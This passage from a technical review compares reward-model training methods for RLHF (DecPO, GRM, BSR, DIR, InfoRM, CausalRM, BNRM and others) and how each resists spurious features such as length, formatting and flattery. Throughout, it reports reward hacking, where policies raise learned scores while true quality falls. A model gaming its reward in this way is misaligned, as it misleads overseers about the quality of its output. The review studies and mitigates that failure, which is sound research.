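| Llama 3 instruct, toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
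| Llama 3 instruct, reframing | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 instruct, sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO beat DPO in all nine comparisons and the L1 penalty in eight. The consistency is encouraging, but individual gaps may be unreliable. All the toxicity scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 prompts. If so, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 12-point gain is less than two standard errors. Results also depended heavily on which block received the penalty, with middle blocks working best for toxicity and very early ones for reframing.

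Another weakness of the sycophancy test is that the chosen answer in its training pairs always conflicts with the user's profile. For a user who opposes all animal products, for example, the chosen answer defends eating them responsibly. A policy could therefore do well by learning to disagree with the user, which is also a narrow criterion.

Yan and colleagues do not make clear whether DecPO decorrelates the entries of the activations, as VICReg and Barlow Twins do, or the activations for different inputs. They present the penalty as the same kind of regulariser as those two methods, but they measure its effect by the cosine similarity between activations for different inputs. The formula could mean either, because they do not say whether the rows of z are inputs or entries.

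The difference matters. The vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are perpendicular, so after scaling to length 1 they incur no penalty as inputs, although their first two entries are always equal. If z holds n inputs scaled to length 1, the penalty equals

n²/P − n,

where P is the participation ratio without centring. Lowering it spreads the batch over more directions but need not make any two entries uncorrelated.

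Separating inputs in the hidden state of an explicit reward model could be harmful. Training the head on one pair adds a multiple of h_chosen − h_rejected to w. This changes another response's score only if that response's hidden state is not perpendicular to the difference. If all hidden states were perpendicular to one another, training the head on one pair would not change the score of any other response. DecPO's small weight and its position inside the network make this extreme case unlikely, but the potential harm is a reason not to treat the two kinds of decorrelation as interchangeable.

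DecPO also produced larger reward margins than DPO on both training and evaluation pairs. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model captured more diverse features. But they also argue that DPO overfits because it keeps increasing the margins, which can lead it to exploit shortcuts. A larger margin could come from better features or from greater confidence in the same ones.

The study did not test reward hacking. It did not train a policy against a separate reward model, track quality as optimisation continued, or edit attributes such as length to see which ones the implicit reward depended on.

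Its results may also not carry over to explicit reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models with the same data and loss. The implicit models relied more on the specific wording of responses. They usually ranked responses less accurately than the explicit models after paraphrasing or translation, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

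Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how training on one response changes the rewards of others. In an explicit model, the effect depends mainly on how similar the responses' hidden states are. In an implicit model, it also depends on the tokens, so raising one response's reward can lower that of another with the same meaning but different words. A penalty on hidden states might therefore have a larger effect, good or bad, on an explicit model.

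### Diversity in the weights of an ensemble

Another approach applies a diversity penalty to weights instead of hidden states. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues trained five reward models on one shared language model in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024). They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds the product BA of two thin, trainable matrices to each adapted weight matrix.

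Five such additions can end up nearly alike. To prevent this, Zhai and colleagues stacked the five A matrices and maximised

‖A‖_* / ‖A‖_F,

the sum of the stack's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If each member's A were a single row of equal length, this ratio would be 1 for identical rows and √5 ≈ 2.24 for perpendicular ones.

Ensemble members with diverse weights can still give similar scores. LoRA initializes B to zero, so at first the A matrices can differ by any amount without affecting any score. In the experiments, the diversity term raised the accuracy of an ensemble based on Llama 2 7B from 71.0% to 72.0% and slightly improved its calibration. The accuracy of a smaller ensemble stayed at 69.7%.

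The diversity term mainly improved the ensemble's uncertainty estimate, the standard deviation of the five scores. In an ordinary LoRA ensemble, this standard deviation rose quickly early in policy training and then did little to distinguish good summaries from those of an over-optimised policy. With the diversity term, it rose more gradually.

Even so, a policy trained on the diverse ensemble's average score over-optimised it. This stopped only when Zhai and colleagues subtracted the uncertainty from the reward. Diversity therefore helped by making the members' disagreement informative, but it did not make the average score safe to optimise. If all five members favoured long answers, they would agree, and the uncertainty would not reveal this shared bias.

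### Keeping the hidden state useful for text

A developer can also protect the hidden state by requiring it to remain useful for predicting text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the language model's original output layer next to the reward head and trained both on the same hidden states. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) minimises

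(1 − α) · L_rank + α · L_text,

with α = 0.01 by default. In the version they recommend, L_text rewards the network for giving the chosen response a high probability. Joint Reward Modeling later combined ranking and language losses in a similar way for image editing.

The derivation of GRM's text loss starts with an adversarial policy that seeks high rewards while staying close to a reference model. Substituting the formula for the best such policy produces terms that resemble ordinary language-model training. But GRM then replaces that policy, which the reward model would determine, with a separate output layer, so the derivation motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee robustness.

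The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter language model. The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, while HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain different kinds of prompts and responses.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen network, trained head | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned, ranking loss only | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
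| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen network, trained head | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned, ranking loss only | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen network, trained head | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned, ranking loss only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, fine-tuning improved accuracy on data from the training source but lowered it on HHH-Alignment, from 68.8% to 65.1%. This fits the suggestion that preference training can damage what a model learned in pretraining, though MT-Bench accuracy barely changed. With more data, fine-tuning beat the frozen network on every test. GRM was the most accurate throughout, and its advantage was largest on HHH-Alignment.

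The extra layer in GRM's default head, which the ordinary fine-tuned model lacks, does not explain GRM's gains. With a linear head instead, a 7-billion-parameter GRM trained on 40,000 pairs scored 78.3% on RewardBench, compared with 68.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

A more informative control computed L_text on general pretraining text, which contains no information about which responses people chose. With 40,000 pairs, this version reached 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, keeping half of GRM's gain, and 72.9% on MT-Bench, keeping almost all of it. Preserving the network's ability to model text seems to account for much of the improvement.

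Yang and colleagues also optimised policies against their reward models and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. When they kept the best of up to 405 responses, the larger GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. They then trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. The learned score rose under both reward models, but the gold score rose only under GRM and soon began to fall under the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred the answers of the GRM-trained policy on 68 of 100 prompts with the smaller reward model and on 73 with the larger one.

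This is stronger evidence on reward hacking than DecPO provides, but later work found limits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, 2025) trained GRM on one dataset and optimised against it on prompts from another. The gold score still rose under PPO but fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. They also report that GRM is sensitive to the weight on its text loss. Yang and colleagues found worse results on new kinds of data at α = 0.1.

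Zhang and colleagues used attribute ratings instead of text prediction. Their method, SMORM, has a second head that predicts ratings for properties such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity from the same hidden state. The gold score rose in both tests, even when they used only the preference head to score responses.

They also proved that a high preference score sets a lower limit on the average predicted rating, under assumptions that include a positive relationship between preferences and ratings. However, a single attribute can make the average high, so the theorem does not rule out narrow reliance.

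Text prediction and attribute prediction both specify what kind of information the hidden state should keep, whereas a variance or decorrelation penalty can be satisfied by any information that varies. The GRM experiments show better generalisation, but they did not measure effective rank or edit single attributes, so they don't show whether the improvement came from avoiding representational collapse or from a score that relies on more features.

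### Does a variance floor conflict with stable norms?

Some research blames reward hacking on too much spread in the hidden states, which might seem to argue against a variance floor. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the score as

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the head and the hidden state. They found that the head's length stays near its starting value of about 1 during training. The gradient for the head is small at first because the hidden states of the two responses are close together, and small later because the margin is already large. Training therefore enlarges the margin mostly by moving the hidden states. As it does so, the distance between chosen and rejected states grows and becomes more variable.

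Hong and colleagues argue that excessive variation in the hidden-state norm ‖h‖ is the main cause of poor generalisation. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds the square of each batch's average score to the loss. With a linear head, this penalty is (w·h̄)², where w is the head's weight vector and h̄ is the batch's average hidden state.

BSR does not directly penalise large margins. A pair with scores of 100 and −100 averages zero and adds nothing to the penalty. If a batch contains n independent pairs, the expected penalty is

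μ² + v/n,

where μ is the overall average score and v is the variance of the pairs' average scores. BSR therefore discourages scores that shift up or down from one prompt to another. The ranking loss leaves these shifts free, because they cancel within each pair.

In the experiments, BSR reduced the variation in hidden-state norms and improved accuracy on unseen prompts, on responses from unseen models, and when both were unseen. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, it raised accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5%. Policies trained on these rewards wrote answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate. The shorter answers suggest that the policies exploited length less, though a controlled edit would test this more directly.

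A variance floor limits how little each entry varies, while the concern of Hong and colleagues is how much the length of the whole vector varies. For normally distributed hidden states with mean zero that use many directions, the variance of ‖h‖ is approximately

T / (2P),

where T is the total variance and P is the participation ratio. With T fixed, spreading the variance over more directions makes the norms more uniform. The table shows the effect for a hidden state with a total variance of 4,096.

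| Equal directions in use | Standard deviation of ‖h‖ |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 11 |
| 1 | 39 |

A penalty that spreads out a collapsed hidden state could therefore support the aim of BSR. It would conflict with that aim if its floor increased the total variance without using more directions. For instance, doubling every entry of the hidden states doubles the standard deviation of their norms. VICReg's floor also sets no upper limit on the variance, so it would not prevent the growth that Hong and colleagues observed.

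A penalty that holds every variance at 1 and every covariance at 0 would be more restrictive. The variance of the score would then equal the head's squared length, ‖w‖², which would be about 1 if the length stayed near its starting value. Training on the ranking loss might lengthen the head, however, and the calculation of norms does not apply to hidden states with a large shared mean. Whether a variance floor helps or harms in practice would therefore depend on the scale it imposes.

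### A shared shift that ranking barely constrains

A shared mean can also cause problems. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that training language models directly on preferences moved the final hidden states of chosen and rejected responses by nearly the same vector, b. They calculated b as the average difference between the trained and original models' hidden states.

In four runs whose text generation collapsed, b lowered the average log-probability per token of both responses by 15 to 65 but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. The ranking loss depends on that difference, so it did little to stop b from growing.

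The output layer turns b into a higher score for some tokens than for others. Once the boost to one token exceeds the original model's preference for its usual choice, the model can generate that token instead. One version of Llama 2 ranked the best of several unseen responses first 99.5% of the time, even though almost all its own samples repeated a meaningless token. The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of 17 families of base models under the study's main loss.

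Several interventions suggest that b helps cause the collapse. Adding b to an untrained copy of the model recreated the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. In one collapsed model, removing half of b's effect on the output layer cut the share of degenerate samples from 100% to zero.

Li and colleagues then changed the training loss in two ways. They subtracted b when scoring rejected responses, so that enlarging b could no longer lower those scores. They also penalised b's length, its largest effects on the vocabulary, or both. With these changes, none of the four base models collapsed at training lengths where the versions trained with the original loss had. Accuracy on unseen pairs remained between 94% and 96%.

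Standard DPO also produced a shared shift, but it was smaller and caused no collapse, even with three times the usual training. The loss that led to collapse increased the difference in average log-probabilities per token to about 42, compared with about 0.3 for DPO. So this result is no reason to expect the same failure in every preference-trained model.

In an explicit reward model with a linear head, a shared shift in the hidden states adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking loss doesn't change. The repeated-token failure cannot occur in a reward head because it has no vocabulary. That failure could matter for a model such as GRM, which also uses its hidden states to predict text.

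VICReg's variance and covariance penalties would not detect the shift either, because both subtract the batch average first. BSR would penalise only the part of the shift that lies along w. SIGReg would penalise a shift in any direction, because its target distribution has mean zero.

A text loss protects only partially. When Li and colleagues rewarded Llama 2 for giving chosen responses a high probability but did not control b, only 2% of samples degenerated. But on rejected responses, one rare token received 71% of the probability mass that training moved away from the original model's choices.

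Their results also weaken the evidence from DecPO's larger margins. The untreated run with the largest margin on unseen data typically collapsed. Across 17 versions of Llama 2, the more accurately a version ranked unseen pairs, the less often a public reward model scored its writing above the original model's (rank correlation −0.78).

### The missing experiment

Preliminary searches found no study that adds the VICReg or Barlow Twins penalties to an explicit reward model and then optimises a policy against it. Such a study may exist, because the searches did not systematically cover language, vision and robotics.

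A useful experiment would be to train reward models with and without the penalties, using the same pretrained network and the same preference pairs, in which length and correctness are correlated. Researchers could then compare how the models' scores change under controlled edits of length and correctness.

Fitting a new head to pairs in which length and correctness vary independently would show whether the penalties had preserved useful information that the original head did not use. Finally, training policies against both the original and refitted heads, and measuring true quality throughout, would show whether either benefit survives optimisation.

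## Is it better to remove suspect features than to spread information out?

Variance and decorrelation penalties treat every direction in the hidden state alike, so they can't target length or any other specific attribute. A developer can be more selective by penalising the score for depending on a named attribute, or by limiting how much information about a response reaches the reward head. Naming an attribute works only for faults that someone has thought of. Limiting information doesn't require anyone to identify faults in advance, but which information remains depends on what predicts the training labels.

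### Giving length its own head

ODIN, a method that Lichang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts two reward heads on the same hidden state, one for quality and one for length. With r_Q and r_L for their outputs, a loss of this kind is

L = −log σ(m_Q + m_L) + λ(|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)),

where m_Q and m_L are the margins that the two heads give a pair, and ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch. The two heads explain the preferences together, while the penalty moves whatever tracks length into r_L. Policy training then uses r_Q alone.

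This penalty can overcorrect in the same way as removing a covariance direction from the head. Take the earlier example in which correctness and length correlate at 0.8, and suppose that annotators care only about correctness. The split

r_Q = correctness − 0.8 × length and r_L = 0.8 × length

satisfies the penalty perfectly, and the two scores add up to correctness. Once the developer drops r_L, the remaining score is biased against long answers, although the annotators had no bias about length. If the attributes are normally distributed, it orders only about 70% of random pairs correctly. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested show a similar bias, although its cause is unknown.

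ArmoRM, whose 19 outputs include one for verbosity, allows a correction without any change to the training loss. For each other output r_k, the developer computes

r_k − λ_k · r_verbosity, with λ_k = Cov(r_k, r_verbosity) / Var(r_verbosity),

which makes the result uncorrelated with verbosity. This is cheap, but it can overcorrect in the same way as the two-headed loss. It also holds only for the responses used to compute λ_k. If helpfulness and verbosity have equal variance and correlate at 0.8, then λ_k is 0.8. If their correlation drops to 0.3 in a later policy's responses, the corrected score has a correlation of −0.46 with verbosity.

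### Penalising several shortcuts together

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, extend the idea to several attributes. Their method, PRISM, measures length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and uses GPT-4o to rate properties such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. With Φ_j for the measurement of attribute j and m for the margin, the loss is

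−log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ ρ(r, Φ_j)²,

K = Σ α_j exp(−‖Φ_j(chosen) − Φ_j(rejected)‖² / ω_j²).

The correlation terms discourage correlation between the score and any listed attribute across a batch. K is close to 1 when two responses match on the listed attributes and close to 0 when they differ widely. Subtracting K requires a slightly larger margin for matched pairs, where the shortcuts cannot explain the preference. The effect is small because Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1, which makes a matched pair's gradient at most about 11% larger.

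The list of shortcut features also includes GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness. Penalizing any correlation between the score and helpfulness works against the purpose of most reward models.

PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of similar size and 87.0 for GRM, the next best method. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the runner-up. The models had different training data, so gaps of less than one point are weak evidence that PRISM's loss caused the improvement. On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length.

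Even so, PRISM's accuracy was only 46.9% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted. Another 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0%. The gap may be partly because PRISM's list did not include formatting. A policy can likewise start exploiting an unlisted attribute once the listed ones no longer raise its reward.

### Dependence that correlation misses

A correlation penalty would miss a score that peaks at medium length. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore penalise mutual information. The mutual information between a and b is

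I(a; b) = E[log(p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b)))],

which is zero only if a and b are independent. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; b),

where "preference" is the reward model's prediction and b is the attribute to remove. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss serves for the first term, since lowering it raises a lower bound on that term.

Measuring the second term directly is impractical, so DIR uses the hidden states. A prediction that the network computes from the hidden states cannot contain more information about b than they do. Each training step then has four parts:

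1. For every pair, take the difference in hidden state between the chosen and rejected responses, and record b. For length, b is 1 if the chosen response is longer and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a small two-layer classifier to predict b from the difference.
3. Average the log-probability that the classifier gives to each pair's own b, and subtract the average that it gives to the values of b from the whole batch.
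4. Update the reward model to lower the ranking loss plus λ times this result.

If half the pairs have b = 1 and the classifier always assigns probability 0.9 to the correct value, step 3 gives 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, step 3 gives zero. This estimate is a reliable upper limit on the mutual information only if the classifier is good, because a weak classifier may miss information that the reward head can use.

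The table compares DIR with ordinary training. For the sycophancy test, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one response in 40% of training pairs, and that response was the chosen one in 70% of those pairs. In the test, they added the phrase to the rejected responses. For the formatting test, the reward models learned from data in which about 2% of the pairs contained the same text twice, with the version that used bold or a list labelled as better.

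| Test | Ordinary training | DIR |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with length | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| Accuracy with flattery in the rejected response | 82.6% | 88.6% |
| How often bold text wins | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| How often a list wins | 92.5% | 52.0% |

DIR almost eliminated the formatting bias but barely reduced the correlation with length. The formatting bias came from artificial pairs with identical content, so the reward model could drop it without losing information about quality. Length is harder to separate from quality, and some of the remaining correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

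Policies trained on DIR's scores did better than those trained on rival scores. When training started from Llama 3.1 8B, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, although three quarters of that gain came from a single trivia test. Answers were also shorter, averaging 679 tokens compared with 754 for the baseline.

DIR can also penalise two attributes at once, using a classifier for each. On data with the flattering phrase, penalising length alone cut the score's correlation with length from 0.481 to 0.424. Adding a sycophancy penalty raised the correlation slightly, to 0.445, but gave the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench, 70.0% compared with 67.3% for ordinary training.

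DIR records length as b, which indicates only which response is longer, and this has two weaknesses. First, it can miss the case that motivates using mutual information. If lengths are spread evenly around their average and the hidden state encodes only the distance from that average, the hidden state contains no information about which response is longer, so the penalty is zero. Second, the penalty is zero if the chosen response is longer in every training pair, because b never varies and no hidden state can contain information about it, even if the score depends entirely on length.

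DIR can also remove too much. If correctness and length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, a response that is half a standard deviation more correct than its rival is longer 68% of the time, and this rises to 97% when the gap is two standard deviations. A hidden state that encodes only correctness therefore still helps the classifier predict b, and a large λ would make it harder to distinguish slightly better answers from much better ones.

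### Limiting what the reward head receives

InfoRM avoids naming attributes. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, insert a random vector s, called the latent, between the language model and the reward head. With X for the responses and Y for the preference label, training aims to maximise

I(s; Y) − β · I(X; s | Y).

The first term is the information the latent contains about the label, and the second is the information it contains about the responses beyond the label. β sets the strength of the penalty on that extra information.

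Neither term can be computed exactly, but each has a usable bound. For any predictor q of the label from the latent,

I(s; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(Y | s)],

where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, a constant. With the Bradley–Terry model as q, raising this bound means lowering the usual ranking loss. For the second term, s depends on the label only through the responses, so

I(X; s | Y) = I(X; s) − I(s; Y) ≤ I(X; s) ≤ E[KL(p(s | x) ‖ ψ(s))],

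where ψ is any fixed distribution. InfoRM uses a normal distribution centred on zero with equal variance in every direction. The final loss for a pair is

−log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) + β(KL_chosen + KL_rejected),

where g is a small network that turns the latent into a score. For each response, the language model supplies a mean μ and a spread τ for every entry of the latent, and training draws the entry as μ + τε, with ε a standard normal random number. If ψ has variance 1, the penalty for one entry is

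½(μ² + τ² − 1 − log τ²).

An entry with mean μ = 0 and spread τ = 1 for every response is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty. To tell responses apart, an entry's mean or spread must vary between responses, and either kind of variation adds to the penalty. For example, an entry with a mean of 1 or −1 and a spread of 0.5 adds 0.82.

This also makes collapse harder to measure. If every entry is pure noise, the sampled latents vary equally in all directions and have the highest possible effective rank, although they contain no information about the responses. The effective rank of a bottlenecked reward model is therefore meaningful only if the developer computes it from the means of the latents.

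Miao and colleagues trained reward models and policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers. With Qwen2.5-7B on one set of general instructions, the InfoRM policy won 71% of comparisons with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model and lost 12%. But against a policy trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, the InfoRM policy won 30% and lost 38% on prompts about harmlessness.

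### A bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the labels

Li and colleagues object that InfoRM's bottleneck has no term for whether an attribute is a good reason to prefer a response. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the longer response is chosen in 80% of pairs and the more correct response in 75%, with the errors independent given the label. For simplicity, assume the latent variable encodes which response is longer, which is more correct, both, or neither.

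| What the latent records | Information about the label | Other information | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness | 0.131 | 0.562 | 0.075 | 0.018 |
| Length | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| Both | 0.278 | 1.063 | 0.172 | 0.065 |

With a weak bottleneck, the best latent keeps both length and correctness. For any β between about 0.15 and 0.39, the best latent keeps length and discards correctness, so the tighter bottleneck narrows the score by removing the wrong attribute.

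The result is different if length predicts the labels only because it correlates with correctness. Once the latent contains correctness, length adds no information about the label, so the bottleneck can discard it without making predictions less accurate. This works only if the language model represents correctness clearly. If the latent has just a noisy estimate of correctness, length still helps to predict the label and may remain in the latent.

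### Splitting the hidden state in two

CausalRM adds a second latent to InfoRM's design. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the information in the hidden state h between "causal" factors z_c, which should contain what determines the preference, and "non-causal" factors z_n, which should contain everything else. The reward head receives only z_c. A decoder d reconstructs h from both parts, and another network, the adversary, tries to predict the preference from z_n. The reward model minimises

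L_rank + λ_c KL_c + λ_rec‖h − d(z_c, z_n)‖² + λ_n KL_n − λ_adv L_adv.

L_adv is the adversary's Bradley–Terry loss. The adversary is trained to lower it, while the minus sign trains the rest of the network to raise it by removing predictive information from z_n.

This loss does not remove spurious attributes from z_c. If length predicts the labels, the adversary pushes it out of z_n, but the reconstruction term still rewards keeping it somewhere, which leaves only z_c. The name "causal" describes the aim of the split, but the loss can only sort information by how well it predicts the labels.

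CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with this kind of attribute. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it to each response independently, the chosen response was the one with the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one had it. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at the same rate in chosen and rejected responses, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. CausalRM's loss function gives no reason to expect such a small drop, so the result is encouraging but hard to generalise from.

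They also trained policies on school and competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

| Reward model | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% |

GoalRM is a rival method that changes the representation with a contrastive loss. During policy training with InfoRM, the learned score kept rising while accuracy fell, which Yang and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. They ran InfoRM as a baseline, so its poor result may partly reflect how they tuned it. The result still shows that a bottleneck can fail badly in policy training even when its test accuracy is close to an ordinary reward model's. On preference pairs from the same distribution, InfoRM's accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary reward model.

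### Sparse factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, narrow the score itself. Their reward model, BNRM, computes

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …,

where θ_k measures how strongly factor k is present in a response and Φ_k is the factor's weight for all responses. None of these numbers can be negative, so a factor can only add to the score. The model has to represent a fault in a response as the absence of something good.

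BNRM treats both θ and Φ as random. Training minimises the ranking loss plus

η · KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) + η · KL(q(Φ) ‖ p(Φ)),

where q is the distribution that the network learns and p is a gamma distribution chosen to favour values near zero. Most factors are therefore inactive in any one response, and many have almost no weight in any response. In 25.5% of test pairs, the factor strengths θ alone would have ranked the responses wrongly, and the weights Φ corrected the order.

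On the hard part of RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length was 0.488 with ordinary training and 0.123 with BNRM, even though the loss contained no information about length. With 40,000 training pairs, BNRM also raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 83.6%, but InfoRM, a simpler bottleneck, did just as well at 83.9%.

The policy results are weaker than reported. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points for two policies, but BNRM's averages cover eight benchmarks, while the baseline averages match those that Li and colleagues computed over those eight and a difficult ninth. Over the same eight benchmarks, the gains are about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the larger gain comes from a trivia test and a reading test.

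Sparsity has the same limitation as InfoRM's bottleneck. If a factor for length predicts the labels better than a factor for correctness, a prior that strongly favours few factors will favour length. The falling correlation suggests that this did not happen in Duan and colleagues' data, but the prior does not prevent it.

### Keeping dimensions or discarding them

Bottlenecks and variance penalties have opposite effects on how much a latent entry varies across responses. Suppose an entry's means are centred on zero with standard deviation v across responses, and the added noise has variance 1. InfoRM's penalty on that entry averages v²/2, while VICReg's variance floor, applied to the means, adds a penalty of 1 − v when v is below 1.

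| Spread of the means, v | Bottleneck penalty | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Using a bottleneck and a variance penalty on the same vector would partly cancel their effects, because the bottleneck lets an entry collapse unless it helps to predict preferences, while the penalty keeps it spread out regardless.

A richer hidden state seems safer if a developer may need the information later, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes a complication when annotators disagree. In its example, two thirds of annotators prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This can happen when three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

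Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference corresponds to a score difference of log 2, or 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08. But (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) is always zero, so no set of scores can match all three preferences.

Suppose one representation gives A and C the same hidden state, while another separates all three responses. The table splits each representation's excess loss into the embedding loss described earlier and the remainder, which the paper calls the agreement cost. Each value is an average over random pairs, including pairs of a response with itself, and assumes the best possible head.

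| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges A and C | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Separates all three | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

When A and C share a hidden state, B wins against one and loses to the other, so the merged preference is an even split and equal scores fit it perfectly. Giving A and C separate hidden states exposes the cycle. This richer representation removes one part of the loss but adds the same amount to the other part.

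The paper proves that, under mild conditions, lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions as a representation becomes finer. Even so, if the head can be any function, the best achievable total loss cannot rise, because the head can ignore the new detail and reproduce the old scores. In experiments on three real preference datasets, however, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. Limits on the head or on the amount of training data could produce that pattern.

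A decorrelation penalty may therefore help a developer see disagreements that a single score cannot represent, while a bottleneck may hide them. With either method, the developer still has to decide whose preferences the score should follow.

### Which strategy suits which data

Penalising an attribute makes sense when the developer knows what it is and it varies separately from quality in the data. DIR's formatting test is the clearest case, because the same text appeared with and without bold type. If the attribute normally accompanies quality, the developer also needs controlled edits to check for overcorrection, since a correlation near zero can hide a penalty on, for example, good long answers.

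A bottleneck is better suited to removing attributes that nobody has named, provided they have no further influence on the labels once the relevant features are accounted for. Topic, writing style and chance features of the training set may all meet this condition. However, a head trained later cannot use the discarded information, so a developer who expects to collect better labels may prefer to keep the hidden state broad and restrict only the head.

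None of these methods can help when nothing in the data separates the attribute from quality. In the earlier example of underdetermination, correctness and length always differed together within a pair. If they also rise and fall together across all responses, any score that varies correlates perfectly with length, so a strong enough correlation penalty would cause score collapse. A bottleneck could keep either attribute, and a decorrelation penalty would have no difference between them to preserve.

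New comparisons can distinguish between the three scores in that example, 2 × correctness, correctness + length, and 2 × length, which all had the same loss. On a pair where the better response is one standard deviation more correct but one standard deviation shorter, their losses are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. The number of such pairs a developer would need is uncertain. In DIR's formatting test, about 2% of the training pairs were enough to create a strong bias. A small share of well-chosen comparisons might be enough to correct one, but Li and colleagues did not test this.
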